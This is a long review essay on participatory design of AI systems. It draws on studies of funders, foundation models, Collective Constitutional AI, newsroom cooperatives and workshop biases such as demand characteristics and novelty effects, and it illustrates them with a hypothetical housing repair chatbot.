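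Later researchers qualified Woolgar's argument. *Reconfiguring the User* draws on fieldwork on a software development method with extensive user involvement, and argues that users and the designers' own organisations also configure the designers. A landlord's data team may be no freer than the tenants to propose a second repair crew. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams use Woolgar's paper to argue that STS should pay more attention to its methods. They recommend linking several studies of a technology instead of relying on studies of single moments. Researchers cannot learn from usability trials, for example, what schools did with the computers afterwards.

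Neither concept explains why people with different aims join the same project. *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) tries to explain this through a case of scallop research in Brittany. In the 1970s, the scallop stock in St Brieuc Bay was shrinking. Three French researchers had seen growers in Japan raise young scallops on underwater collectors, where they were safe from predators, and wanted to know whether the French species would also attach itself to collectors.

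The researchers' reports described each of the other parties as having a stake in that question. In these accounts, the fishermen were ruining themselves by overfishing but cared about their future income, the researchers' scientific colleagues wanted to know more about scallops, and the scallops would accept a shelter. All of them could get what they wanted through the researchers' programme. Callon calls such a programme an "obligatory passage point" and setting it up "problematisation". The researchers then had to hold the others to their roles, coordinate those roles, and make sure that each group's spokesmen really represented it. Callon calls the whole process "translation", and it can fail, as it did in St Brieuc Bay.

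The fishermen's representatives were already worried about the problem when the researchers came home with a technique. Overfishing was one of the causes, so fishing less was another possible response, but a research programme about whether larvae attach to collectors did not address that option.

The team behind the damp sorter might tell tenants that it will bring faster repairs, the landlord that it will save money, and the council that it will reduce complaints. Each then has a reason to support the sorter without being forced to. Callon's account offers a way to test such promises by asking whether each party could reach its goal without the sorter. The tenants could, if the landlord hired more people. Callon asks observers to stay impartial, and he does not treat passage points as bad in themselves. A tenants' association could also create one by persuading everyone that nothing can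 happen until an independent surveyor has inspected the homes.

### Who simplifies, and whether they can undo it

Every design leaves things out, so it may seem unfair to blame a model for doing so. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) points out that abstraction is a general principle of systems that combine people and technology. The repair crew's job sheet, for example, also reduces a family's bad winter to an address and a room. Passi and Barocas write that such translations are always imperfect but can offer new ways to deal with complex problems. A criticism of the sorter based only on what it leaves out would apply equally to a second repair crew.

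This objection is correct, but it doesn't settle who chooses what to leave out or whether anyone can reverse the choice. Armstrong and Winter (2026), in *The ethical application of artificial intelligence in digital health*, argue that discussions of responsible AI tend to neglect who defines the problem. They cite a widely used algorithm that treated the cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. Black patients often incurred lower costs than White patients with similar needs, so they had to be sicker to get the same risk score.

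Armstrong and Winter contrast this with emPHasis-10, a short questionnaire for people with pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). Its developers interviewed patients before testing it statistically, and it covers matters such as breathlessness, confidence, independence and the effects on family life. The questionnaire also simplifies the illness, but it keeps what patients said mattered. Armstrong and Winter acknowledge that reporting bias and patients' expectations can distort such measures, and they would use it alongside clinical ones.

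They recommend that teams frame the problem together with patients, and with carers where relevant, before a specification defines success. They argue that adding patients' stories to the data is not enough if patients have no say in which questions matter. Their article is an argument built around one disease, and when they published it they had not yet discussed it with the patient groups they planned to consult.

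A simplification is easiest to reverse at the beginning. CarCorp's staff moved from matching to sorting before they had a working system to replace. Passi and Barocas quote an earlier observation by Barocas and others that teams make many of these decisions quickly, before they know whether the system will succeed, and rarely revisit them. The landlord could keep its decision open by continuing to record waiting times and backlog size as well as the model's accuracy. If it records only accuracy, the tenants will have no figures after a year to show that sorting was not enough.

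Outsiders could check how an organisation formulated its problem. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a review that runs from the "value proposition", the case for having the system, to monitoring after launch. They report that many existing tools concentrate on the technical stages and neglect the value proposition. Assessors would interview everyone from the organisation's leaders to the communities its system affects, compare the work with best practice, and recommend improvements. The researchers tried the method on two systems, one of which helps a government agency allocate housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The results were encouraging, but the researchers say the method needs larger and longer studies.

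An assessor who interviewed the tenants and the repair crew would probably soon hear about the shortage of repairs. This would be most useful before the landlord paid for a sorter, but an organisation may not think to commission a review of an AI system until it has decided to get the system.

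## What funders, employers and ready-made models settle in advance

The landlord who bought the damp sorter may have had little choice. If a foundation pays for AI pilots and nobody pays for plasterers, a sorter is the only help tenants can get that year. The people who run a workshop are often as constrained as the people who attend it, because a funder, a manager or a software company has already picked the tool. Most of what researchers know about these pressures comes from studies that each interviewed one or two dozen people. Such studies can show how a tool comes to be chosen early, but not how often this happens.

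### Grants that pay for AI

For *Come to us first* (2024), Lin, Karusala and colleagues interviewed 16 people at community organisations about partnerships that promised "AI for social good". The organisations were non-profits, international bodies and government services, and their partners were mostly universities and technology companies. The interviews, held in 2023, covered 14 projects.

One interviewee's organisation applied to a technology company for a grant, which consisted of three months' work by a student research team. The staff proposed several problems that AI might help with, limiting themselves to ideas that might fit into that time. The company chose a language model for analysing policy documents, although the organisation cared more about another idea. The team published a paper, but the support ended before anyone put the model to use. Together, the terms of the grant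 and the company's choice had ruled out any solution without AI, any problem that takes longer than three months and the organisation's own priority. The interviewee knew there were other ways to solve the problem, but "it was all about what [the grant] was offering us at the time".

Funders can also determine what a team builds. Another interviewee, who worked on a platform for sharing humanitarian data, described a "perverse incentive" to include whatever the donor wanted to see, at the risk that nobody in the field would want the result. Funding also affects who leads a project. An organisation in New Zealand that works on an Indigenous language considered letting its university partner lead a grant application because the university had usually won such grants.

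Only 2 of the 14 projects were deployed: a chatbot that answers farmers' questions and a platform for detecting misinformation during elections. Community organisations had started both projects to meet specific needs. The misinformation team hired a software company itself and ended up with a simple linear regression instead of an advanced AI tool that only specialists could run.

Lin and colleagues conclude that community organisations should help lead projects from the beginning. Their interviews support this, but the deployment figures add little. Seven interviewees had each started a different project for their organisation. Five of these projects had not reached deployment, and the other two were the only projects in the study that had. Even if deployment had nothing to do with who started a project, there would be almost a one-in-four chance that both deployed projects were among those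 seven. Some of the projects were still running, and Lin and colleagues did not interview the funders or the technology teams.

Community organisations sometimes want AI for reasons of their own. The farmers' chatbot came out of what one interviewee called the organisation's "constant reach for what is new out there". Another interviewee valued the publicity from an AI project because it would help with the next funding application. An organisation that depends on grants has good reason to describe its needs as ones that funders will pay to meet. Its application for an AI project is therefore weak evidence that its members wanted AI more than something else.

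Some grants include a particular product. In 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI put $10 million into projects at American news organisations, and the support included credits for ChatGPT. Tseng, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk*, interviewed a recipient who was encouraging journalists to try other tools as well, to avoid getting them "hooked on OpenAI". The newsrooms could use a competitor's model but would have had to pay for it.

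### Papers, products and contracts

Academic researchers also have reasons to start with a tool. Delgado and colleagues surveyed 80 projects and interviewed 12 people who had written papers in the survey, seven of whom worked in universities. Academics need tenure, quick publications and money for students, and many of their projects have to fit into a semester. One interviewee had planned a multi-year project in the hope of getting outside funding.

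Such deadlines favour problems that a team can model with data it already has. In one project that Lin and colleagues studied, academic researchers found a refugee organisation's datasets online, then proposed a partnership to use them to answer a question about migration. Another interviewee said that research labs "finish the paper, and that's it". A computer scientist would struggle to publish the finding that a charity needs another caseworker, but can publish a new model.

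Companies tie participation to their products. For *Going public*, a study for the independent Ada Lovelace Institute, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people who worked at commercial AI labs and three outside experts. Lab staff who wanted to involve the public because they were worried about bias often had to present the work to colleagues as a way to increase revenue. Public participation was expensive, nobody was responsible for it, and it competed with other research, such as making language models more truthful. One interviewee recalled being told to go back to the participants and "get a different answer". Groves and colleagues found that participants got no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the labs.

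Many of the interviewees already cared about participation, but most had not used the methods they could name. Participation in the labs' ordinary work was therefore probably weaker than their accounts suggest. The interviews ran from September 2022 to January 2023, around the release of ChatGPT, and companies may have changed their practice since.

Groves and colleagues also report that research teams had more freedom to set their own agenda and had come across more co-design than product teams. But product teams got clearer feedback than researchers who asked the public about AI in general, because people could see how a specific product might affect them. A company that wants useful feedback therefore has a reason to wait until it has a product to show, when the product's purpose has already been decided.

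In public bodies, some of the limits are legal. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees said that children are affected by social welfare systems but cannot legally make decisions about them. The interviewee also listed others with a stake in an algorithm, including state agencies, judges, attorneys and the agencies' IT contractors. A contract alone can settle the choice of tool. If the housing office has a three-year contract for complaint software, its tenants can reject the software only if the office is willing to pay for it without using it.

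Designers had noticed such limits before AI became their usual subject. Lodato and DiSalvo (2018), in *Institutional constraints*, studied three smart-city projects and named three constraints, including the "sandbox" and the "ideological mismatch", a clash of values. In software, a sandbox is a closed area where people can try things without affecting the live system. A city that let residents test ideas in a pilot while its purchasing department carried on as before would be an example. *Institutioning* (2017), which draws on its authors' experience in an EU-funded project, argues that designers miss institutional influences when they look only at their own fieldwork, as a study of the pilot might if it praised the workshops but left out the purchasing department.

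These pressures help explain why Delgado and colleagues' interviewees could often ask participants how to use AI but not whether to use it. One interviewee wanted participants to be able to change a product's direction, but had become "a little jaded" about whether companies would let them.

### The participatory ceiling

A general-purpose model is a large AI model that a developer trains once and many organisations then adapt. The developer trains it on vast amounts of data, much of it from the internet, before any particular community is involved. If the housing office buys a chatbot built on such a model, neither its staff nor the tenants will have had a say in the training.

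Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) reviewed attempts to give outsiders a say in foundation models in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*. In one widespread method, contractors compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they prefer. In others, members of the public help write rules for a model, or invited experts try to make it misbehave. Participants could usually comment on a model's behaviour, but they could not decide its data, its purpose or whether it was released. Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it.

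One reason is commercial. Developers answer to shareholders, have little legal liability for what others do with their models, and might face public criticism from a community board. The other reason would remain even if a charity or a government trained the model. Participation has traditionally relied on people's knowledge of a particular setting, but a general-purpose model is meant for every setting. Suresh and colleagues imagine asking a high-school teacher whether it is more important for a language model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. The teacher could answer, but could say far more about the risks of a tutoring program in their own classroom.

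This second argument applies more to a single community than to the public. Citizens vote on general laws without foreseeing every case, and they could set general limits on AI models the same way. A tenants' association has no such power over a model that also serves millions of other people, who may want something different. Suresh and colleagues use Callon's term "obligatory passage point" for the developer, since anyone who wants the underlying model to work differently has to go through whoever trained it. Publishing a model does not solve this, because few institutions can afford to train or run one at that scale.

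However, much can still change after training. The table shows what tenants might decide if the housing office used a general-purpose model to answer messages about repairs.

| What people can adjust | How it works | What tenants could settle | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The office writes instructions that accompany every message | That the chatbot mentions legal deadlines for repairs and never guesses a date | Whether the model always obeys |
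| Retrieval | The system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the message | Which documents it uses, such as the tenants' own guide to their rights | How the model interprets them |
| Fine-tuning | Engineers train the model further on a smaller set of examples | Which examples, such as messages in the languages tenants speak | Biases that remain from the original training |
| Rules of use | The office and the tenants agree on what the system may do | That it can draft replies but only a person can close a complaint | Anything about the model itself |

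The last row may matter most to a tenant whose complaint the chatbot has misunderstood, and it requires no technical skill. Tenants could also use a rule to exclude the chatbot from repairs entirely, if the office let them.

Suresh and colleagues want most participation to happen at this later stage, divided into two layers. In the "subfloor", organisations in one field share data, audits and rules. For example, patient groups could pool recordings of different dialects to improve a program that transcribes medical appointments. In the "surface" layer, people at a particular clinic would decide whether they want the program. The clinic would not have to test it from scratch, and the patient groups could put more pressure on the developer together than separately. These cases are hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed each with an expert in the field. They acknowledge that splitting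 the work between layers can make it unclear who is responsible for harm.

### What a thousand Americans could decide

The best-documented attempt to involve the public in shaping a general-purpose model itself is Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the experiment in 2023. Anthropic trains its models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe drawing up a second list from public suggestions, training one model on each list and comparing the two models.

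The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. The survey company's tools did not let them match for race. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. They argue that the filter would not distort the sample much, citing a March 2023 survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But about four in ten had not, so the filter may have excluded many people whom such systems would affect.

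Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and could add their own after voting on 30. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. The statements removed as "irrelevant" included requests that the AI report illegal activity and keep up with current events. Huang and colleagues explain that changing a constitution could not give the model these abilities. So these participants were asking for a different product, while the process could only change how the existing one behaved.

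To choose among the 275, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. A statement's score was the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the second:

score = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Since the larger group had nearly twice as many members, about 79% of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees. The median score was 0.70, so at least half of the statements failed.

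*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to call this process a kind of majority rule, because the score prevents a majority from imposing a principle that the other group rejects. But a minority cannot get its own principle adopted either, and the public list omits contested questions. Suresh and colleagues mention one of these, whether a model should put the individual or the collective good first. The rest of the training determines how the model handles such questions.

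The cut-off came from Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted the two models to be comparable, and they thought the training method, which they had not modified, was more likely to work on a list of similar length. These are sensible reasons for an experiment, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no correct number. Still, the length of the company's document determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

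The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions than the one trained on Anthropic's, and it did equally well on language and mathematics tests. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the question in a positive way instead of refusing to answer. But Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely a model follows its constitution, so participants could not find out whether a particular principle had changed anything.

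Participants had no say in whether to build a chatbot, what data to train it on, who could use it and for what, or what would happen to the public's version afterwards. Nobody misled them about the task, since the invitation stated that their suggestions would become rules for training an AI chatbot. The researchers also published the data, the code and a list of the choices they had made themselves, so outsiders can question the cut-off or the filter, which few projects in this field make possible.

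### A language model that newsrooms would own

Tseng and colleagues explored what would happen if participants owned the model instead of advising the company that owned it. They interviewed 20 people in American journalism, including reporters, editors, union organisers and executives, and showed them an invitation to join an imaginary "Newsroom Tooling Alliance". They asked the interviewees what was wrong with the idea and then revised it.

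In the revised proposal, news organisations form a cooperative and contribute articles to a common pool. The cooperative's data scientists fine-tune an open model on the pool, and members vote on what the model may be used for. If they voted to generate match reports from sports scores, for example, they would also check the reports for errors and unequal treatment of men's and women's sport. Members pay cost price for what they use and share any income according to the data they contribute. They can withdraw their data and still sign deals with other AI companies.

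Unlike the participants in Anthropic's experiment, members of the cooperative would decide the model's uses and have a claim on its income. But they would not control what the open model had already learned unless they trained a new one, which the proposal mentions only as an experiment. The interviewees also doubted that the cooperative could hold together. One asked whether it could match what OpenAI would pay for the same articles. Others wondered whether large and small newsrooms should have equal votes, and whether joining might interfere with union negotiations.

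This project also started partly from a technology. It began with conversations about how newsrooms could protect their articles from AI companies that copy them, but the research questions and the imaginary invitation both assumed a language model. The proposal still addresses the original concern by making raising money for members' legal fees an early priority. The researchers had also planned to build a working demonstration, but dropped the plan when they realised how little they knew about newsrooms' finances and rivalries.

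Nobody has built the cooperative's model. In April 2026, four of the five researchers behind the proposal invited about 40 journalists, technologists and organisers to a workshop at Brown University. *Flipping the Script on AI in Newsrooms* (Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign, 2026) reports that participants mentioned LibreChat, an open-source chat program that newsrooms can connect to their own archives and give their own instructions. It is easier to build and adopt than an independent model. In the table above, this is a move from fine-tuning to prompts and retrieval, which give newsrooms less control but let them start sooner.

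The president of the journalists' union told the workshop that 67 collective agreements already contained provisions on how AI may be used, such as allowing it to assist with work but not to generate original work. Like the Norwegian data agreements of the 1970s, these provisions apply to whatever tool the employer buys.

### Whether a little participation beats none

Few of the people in these studies were acting in bad faith. Most of the lab staff whom Groves and colleagues interviewed felt responsible for avoiding tokenism, and Delgado and colleagues' interviewees felt guilty about the people they had left out. One of the latter said that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was better than nothing. The interviewee thought full participation would mean people coming to the office to make every decision, leaving them no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues call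 that description a straw man, since nobody demands it, but people's time is a serious constraint, and many tenants would prefer a two-hour commitment to a chatbot project over a two-year one.

Limited participation can also be useful. A tenant who gets the office to add a button for reaching a human has improved the service, even if nobody asked her whether to use a chatbot. Several of Lin and colleagues' interviewees still valued projects that had fallen short. One said a summer project had helped the institution understand its problem better. But the interviewees depended on such partnerships for future funding, which may have led them to judge the projects more favorably.

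Delgado and colleagues answer that some participation is worse than none, because it can exploit people, strengthen those who already have power, or take the place of something better. *Co-design in the street* adds that in English cities, authorities short of money may use co-design to legitimise plans they have already made and to manage dissent. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue for a public "right to AI". They consider company-led participation only one step better than treating people as consumers, because the company decides how much of the participants' advice to follow.

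A limited workshop can lend legitimacy to a settled decision even if its organisers are sincere. The housing office holds a session on the wording of the chatbot's replies, then announces that it designed the chatbot with tenants. Councillors and journalists assume the tenants wanted it. When other tenants object, the office can reply that it has already consulted the community. An interviewee in Groves and colleagues' study described this kind of reasoning inside a company: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine."

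None of these works measures how often this happens or whether a workshop makes the public more willing to accept a system. The risk depends largely on what the organisers say afterwards. For example, organisers who said "Tenants helped us to word the replies, after we had bought the chatbot" would be claiming no more support than the tenants gave.

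## How workshops influence what participants ask for

Organisers can influence what participants ask for even if they report the requests accurately. Suppose a housing office invites tenants to help design an AI assistant for repairs. It demonstrates a chatbot, hands out cards that describe what AI can do, and asks the tenants what they need. They ask for appointment reminders and a way to send photographs of leaks. They may sincerely want both, and nobody has pressured them. But if the office had begun by asking why people stop reporting repairs, the same tenants might have talked about plumbers who never turn up.

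Much of the evidence on these influences comes from outside AI, from rural development and from experiments with phones and other devices.

### The invitation

In 1992, the anthropologist David Mosse was a consultant to a farming project among the Bhil, a tribal people in one of the poorest parts of India. The British government funded the project, and a large public-sector organisation ran it. The organisers wanted villagers to help set the project's priorities. Teams of eight to ten people stayed in a village for up to four days and used participatory rural appraisal, a set of methods in which residents map their land, rank crops and trees, and chart the seasons.

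Mosse (1993), in *Authority, Gender and Knowledge*, suggests that villagers expressed their needs as things they thought the project could deliver, even though the organisers had not yet set specific objectives or decided the balance between forestry, crops and irrigation. The teams gathered plenty of information about crops, soil and erosion, but none about land encroachment or relations with the forest department, although both were known to be key issues in the area. According to Mosse, villagers thought these matters lay outside the project's remit. Fear may also have kept them quiet, since many suspected that the project would take their land.

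Telling villagers that the goals were up to them did not remove the problem, and it made some more suspicious. In their experience, outsiders who offered "development" wanted something, and these outsiders would not say what. In one village, people refused to cooperate and the team left after a day. A woman there predicted that visitors who sat on the ground with villagers today would be "sitting on our heads" tomorrow. Mosse concluded that the staff first had to satisfactorily explain who they were and what interest they had in the villagers. Similarly, tenants who receive an open invitation from the council's digital innovation team will guess what the team can offer.

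Matching a request to what the organiser can offer can also be a sensible strategy. Mosse looks back on the project decades later in *Can the Experience of Participatory Development Help Think Critically* and writes that farmers restated their needs in the outsiders' terms, sometimes to secure wages, loans or small irrigation works. Others went along with the project's schemes to keep a useful patron. A tenant who asks for a better chatbot may likewise know that the building needs a plumber and that this office cannot provide one.

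### Demonstrations, cards and prototypes

Participants in AI workshops usually get an introduction to the technology. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden et al., 2026) describes two workshops with 14 members of the public, including students, priests and retirees. The researchers first explained AI and AI agents, with positive and negative examples, so that everyone would understand the terms. Participants then completed stories in which they woke up to find that an AI agent had done something "extraordinary" or "awful", and built 14 models of AI agents from materials such as Lego and Play-Doh. They could imagine an agent that did great harm, but every story started with an agent.

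The researchers, from a computer science department, say that they are not objective and may have nudged participants by what they chose to present. They suggest that researchers be aware of their biases and work to reduce the nudging. They did not test how much the introduction influenced the models.

A study of game developers in South Korea used more elaborate materials. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration*, held individual two-hour sessions with seven writers and seven visual designers to find out how generative AI might help the two professions work together. They took their inspiration partly from an earlier study whose materials, as they describe it, helped participants "successfully generate appropriate AI ideas". Before the session, each participant received tutorials on ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. The session itself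 went as follows:

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 5 | Introductions |
| 25 | The participant describes difficulties in working with the other profession |
| 40 | The participant does a writing or design task with AI tools |
| 10 | The participant picks the four or five most important difficulties, and the researchers choose two of them to work on |
| 40 | The participant designs solutions, with cards showing what generative AI can do, examples of the latest tools, and a template |

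Participants filled in a template with an insight, the action AI could take, and the outcome. One designer suggested a conversational AI that could answer questions about a writer's documents, because asking the writer directly was a psychological burden. AI might well ease that burden. A weekly call between writers and designers might too, but the template had no place for a solution without AI. Participants worried, among other things, that AI would reduce communication between colleagues.

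The researchers did ask about difficulties before the AI exercises, and they asked participants to consider the side effects of their own ideas. They also didn't hide that the study's purpose was to explore AI tools. Their results are good evidence of which AI tools these 14 people would like and what worries them about such tools, but weak evidence that they would choose AI over other ways of improving their working relationships, because the researchers never asked them to compare the two.

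A prototype also affects people's judgement, particularly if they think it is new. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, asked 48 people to compare pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" version, depending on the product. The label also raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%. The experiment measured first impressions, so it does not show whether the preference would last.

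In the Indian project, farmers tested new crop varieties on their own fields, and the project used their judgements to choose which ones to develop. Five years later, some of these varieties had almost disappeared from the fields. Mosse explains that the trials had separated the crop from the rest of a farmer's life, including debts, family obligations and the supply of seed and labour. The farmers had judged the crops competently, but under conditions that did not last beyond the trial. Similarly, a tenant who enjoys trying a chatbot for ten minutes in a community hall may have no use for it at home when the boiler has failed and her phone is out of credit.

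### The facilitator's own product

Participants may also want to please the person asking the questions. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for features of a study that let participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and adjust their behaviour to fit. *Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured this effect in 450 short interviews with men in Bangalore, of whom 250 drove auto rickshaws and 200 studied at an elite scientific institute. The interviewers were two female graduate students, an Indian who had grown up in the neighbourhood and a white foreigner who needed a translator to speak to the drivers.

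In the first experiment, 200 men watched the same music clip on two identical phones. The interviewer told them that one phone used "my new player". The clip on that phone was preferred by 103 men, while 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. Men with a preference therefore favored the interviewer's phone by 2.5 to 1, when an unbiased group should have split evenly. The ratio was 5 to 1 (35 against 7) among drivers who spoke to the foreign interviewer. Among students who spoke to the local interviewer, it was 1.7 to 1 (24 against 14), a difference that could be due to chance.

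In the second experiment, one clip was obviously worse, with much lower resolution and half the frame rate. Some participants were told that the worse clip used the interviewer's player, while others were told nothing that linked her to either clip. Each row of the table covers 50 men.

| Participants | Whose player showed the worse clip | Preferred the worse clip | Preferred the better clip | Saw no difference |
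|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody's in particular | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | The local interviewer's | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | The foreign interviewer's | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody's in particular | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | The foreign interviewer's | 10 | 38 | 2 |

The connection with the interviewer made a statistically significant difference in every group that was told about it. A team that sent only the foreign interviewer to the drivers would have concluded that the drivers slightly preferred the worse clip, and a team that sent only the local one would have concluded the opposite. The gap between the two interviewers is less certain than the bias itself, since the gap was not significant in the first experiment and only just significant in the second (p = 0.049). Dell and colleagues also cannot tell whether the gap came from the foreigner's social status, the presence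 of a translator, or both.

Many participants gave detailed reasons for their choice. One student who had watched two identical clips said the interviewer's player had a better frame rate. Dell and colleagues infer that such participants had come to believe what they said and were not simply being polite. A facilitator therefore cannot rule out bias by asking people to explain their choices.

The experiment is limited evidence about co-design because the interviews lasted two or three minutes and the men chose between two video players instead of saying what they needed. They all lived in one Indian city, and people elsewhere may treat researchers with more suspicion than deference. The interviewer also called one player both hers and new, so the "new" label may account for part of the effect. But the pressure to agree could easily be stronger in a workshop, where participants spend an afternoon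 with the people who made the prototype and may depend on them for housing.

### The write-up

After the workshop, the organisers decide what counts as a finding. In one Indian village, residents reported that their houses were collapsing because the wood they traditionally used inside mud walls had become scarce. The project team at first summarised the problem as housing made from local materials instead of cement, which implied that villagers wanted cement houses. Mosse adds that women asked for a hospital, a flour mill and a village shop, and that a team could easily leave these requests out of its summary because they did not fit the categories of natural resource development.

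Women's views were underrepresented before the write-up began. The team held its sessions in public places such as schools, where Bhil women did not usually speak, and in a season when women were busy weeding. The team also had what its members called an "aesthetic bias" towards maps and charts, which impressed colleagues more than notes from a conversation. Fieldworkers who talked with women produced fewer neat charts.

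Organisers of AI projects also filter participants' requests. The researchers who collected public principles for Anthropic's chatbot, for example, set aside requests for abilities that a list of principles could not give it. Some filtering is necessary, because participants may ask for things a chatbot cannot provide, such as a new hospital. But if the discarded requests are left out of the report, readers will conclude that participants wanted only what remains. A housing office could avoid this by publishing the requests it cannot meet, in the tenants' own words, and passing them to whoever can meet them.

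Better records alone would not be enough. Mosse and KRIBP project team (1995) argue in *'People's Knowledge' In Project Planning* that involving local people more in producing knowledge does not ensure that that knowledge influences the plans. Planners still have to reconcile local needs with the project's objectives and their own organisation's demands.

### Participation as tyranny

By the late 1990s, many development agencies had adopted participatory methods, and critics were asking whom the methods served. The best-known attack was *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001), edited by Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari, which included a chapter by Mosse on people's knowledge and patronage. Mosse (2004) summarises the critics' case in *Is Good Policy Unimplementable?*. They argued that participatory methods help outsiders pursue their own agendas more effectively and hide the outsiders' role behind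 talk of "people's control". They also argued that the exercises teach villagers to think and speak as proper beneficiaries, with the kinds of needs planners can use.

Mosse's observations support parts of this, but he objects to the wider style of criticism it comes from. He argues that critics who treat development as a machine for extending bureaucratic power replace a project's official purpose with a hidden one and then stop investigating. They pay too little attention to what staff and villagers are trying to do. People can adopt a project's language for their own purposes, as the farmers did when they sought loans and a patron.

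The women's savings groups in the Indian project are another example. They failed as a financial scheme, but women from scattered hamlets valued them as a place to support one another and solve problems. The groups also let them act together without the traditional feasts and alcohol, which the women connected with debt and domestic violence. A later collection, *From Tyranny to Transformation* (2004), argued that participation could still produce radical change.

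Tenants who meet at a chatbot workshop might similarly form an association and campaign for more plumbers. This would be a benefit of the workshop, but it would not make the office's list of "tenant needs" more accurate.

### AI realism

Some critics think a co-design workshop affects more than what people ask for that day. In *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, Gautam (2024) uses "AI realism" to mean the belief that AI is inevitable and part of the natural order. The term adapts "capitalist realism", the writer Mark Fisher's name for the sense that there is no alternative to capitalism. Gautam uses "AI" to mean the heavily promoted systems that corporations control, not statistical methods in general.

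Gautam observes that companies now offer AI as the answer to problems that people used to tackle together by social and technical means. Participatory projects rarely challenge this, because they ask people to improve an AI system and seldom let them set the agenda. Participants therefore see no alternative. Gautam concludes that co-designing an AI system strengthens the belief that AI is necessary or inevitable, even if participants design the system to criticise existing AI. This belief makes it easier for organisations to dismiss problems that no technology can fix.

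Gautam proposes three changes to participatory design:

- Designers and participants should question scale and efficiency as measures of success, and develop visions of the future based on other values.
- They should explore solutions without AI alongside those with it. Gautam does not expect this always to end in refusal, and thinks it would help people see where they truly need AI.
- They should list the human work that an AI system requires before deciding whether to use it. A "labor accountability card", for example, could record how many people labelled the data, for how long and in what conditions.

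Some parts of this argument have more evidence than others. Gautam cites a survey of 80 projects by Delgado and colleagues to support the claim that participants seldom set the agenda. The claims about hidden work also have sources. Danish clinicians had to change how they recorded patient data to suit an AI system, and more than 25,000 crowd workers helped build ImageNet. These cases show that AI requires work that its promoters tend to leave out, but they do not show that workshops change what people believe about AI.

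Gautam offers no data or citation for the central step in the argument, that co-design reinforces a belief in inevitability. The claim is plausible, but co-design could also weaken that belief. Someone who spends an afternoon finding a chatbot's mistakes may conclude that the council could manage without it. Researchers could test the claim by randomly assigning people to a workshop on an AI system or to one on the underlying problem, and asking them before, just after and some months later whether solving the problem requires AI.

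The proposal to explore other solutions depends only on the premise that people are unlikely to choose an option nobody has mentioned, which is a weaker claim than the result.

### Informing people without steering them

Organisers cannot avoid these influences by saying nothing about AI. In interviews before their main study, Kim, Kim and Choi found that creators with little experience of AI often struggled to imagine how it could fit into their joint work. Tenants who have never heard of software that translates messages will not ask for it, and may not recognise the risks of software that ranks their complaints. Uninformed answers are also influenced by things such as advertising and alarming news stories. Some designers therefore teach participants what AI can do as part of the method.

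It is hard to explain AI to workshop participants without making it seem like the only answer. The table compares some ways of doing this. A method that reduces one bias may leave another unchanged.

| Method | What it could correct | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A facilitator with no connection to the tool | The wish to please its maker | Dell and colleagues tested a script without the connection, and few people preferred the worse clip |
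| A facilitator from the participants' own community | Deference to outsiders | The bias was smaller with Dell and colleagues' local interviewer, but did not disappear |
| Neutral names for the options | The appeal of anything "new" | Ma and colleagues showed that the label alone changes preferences |
| Failures as well as successes | Exaggerated expectations | Schneiders and colleagues gave negative examples but did not measure their effect |
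| Options without AI alongside those with it | The assumption that the answer must be AI | Gautam proposes this but does not test it |
| Questions about events instead of opinions | Polite or hopeful answers | Dell and colleagues recommend this but did not test it |

The first method has the most direct experimental support here, but it solves only part of the problem. Dell and colleagues' neutral script helped people choose fairly between two video players, and it could do the same for tenants choosing between two chatbots. It would not help tenants who need a plumber, because the facilitator would still offer them only chatbots. Dell and colleagues also warn that researchers can rarely remove every sign of their connection with a new system. Even if the facilitator is independent, tenants may well guess who is paying them.

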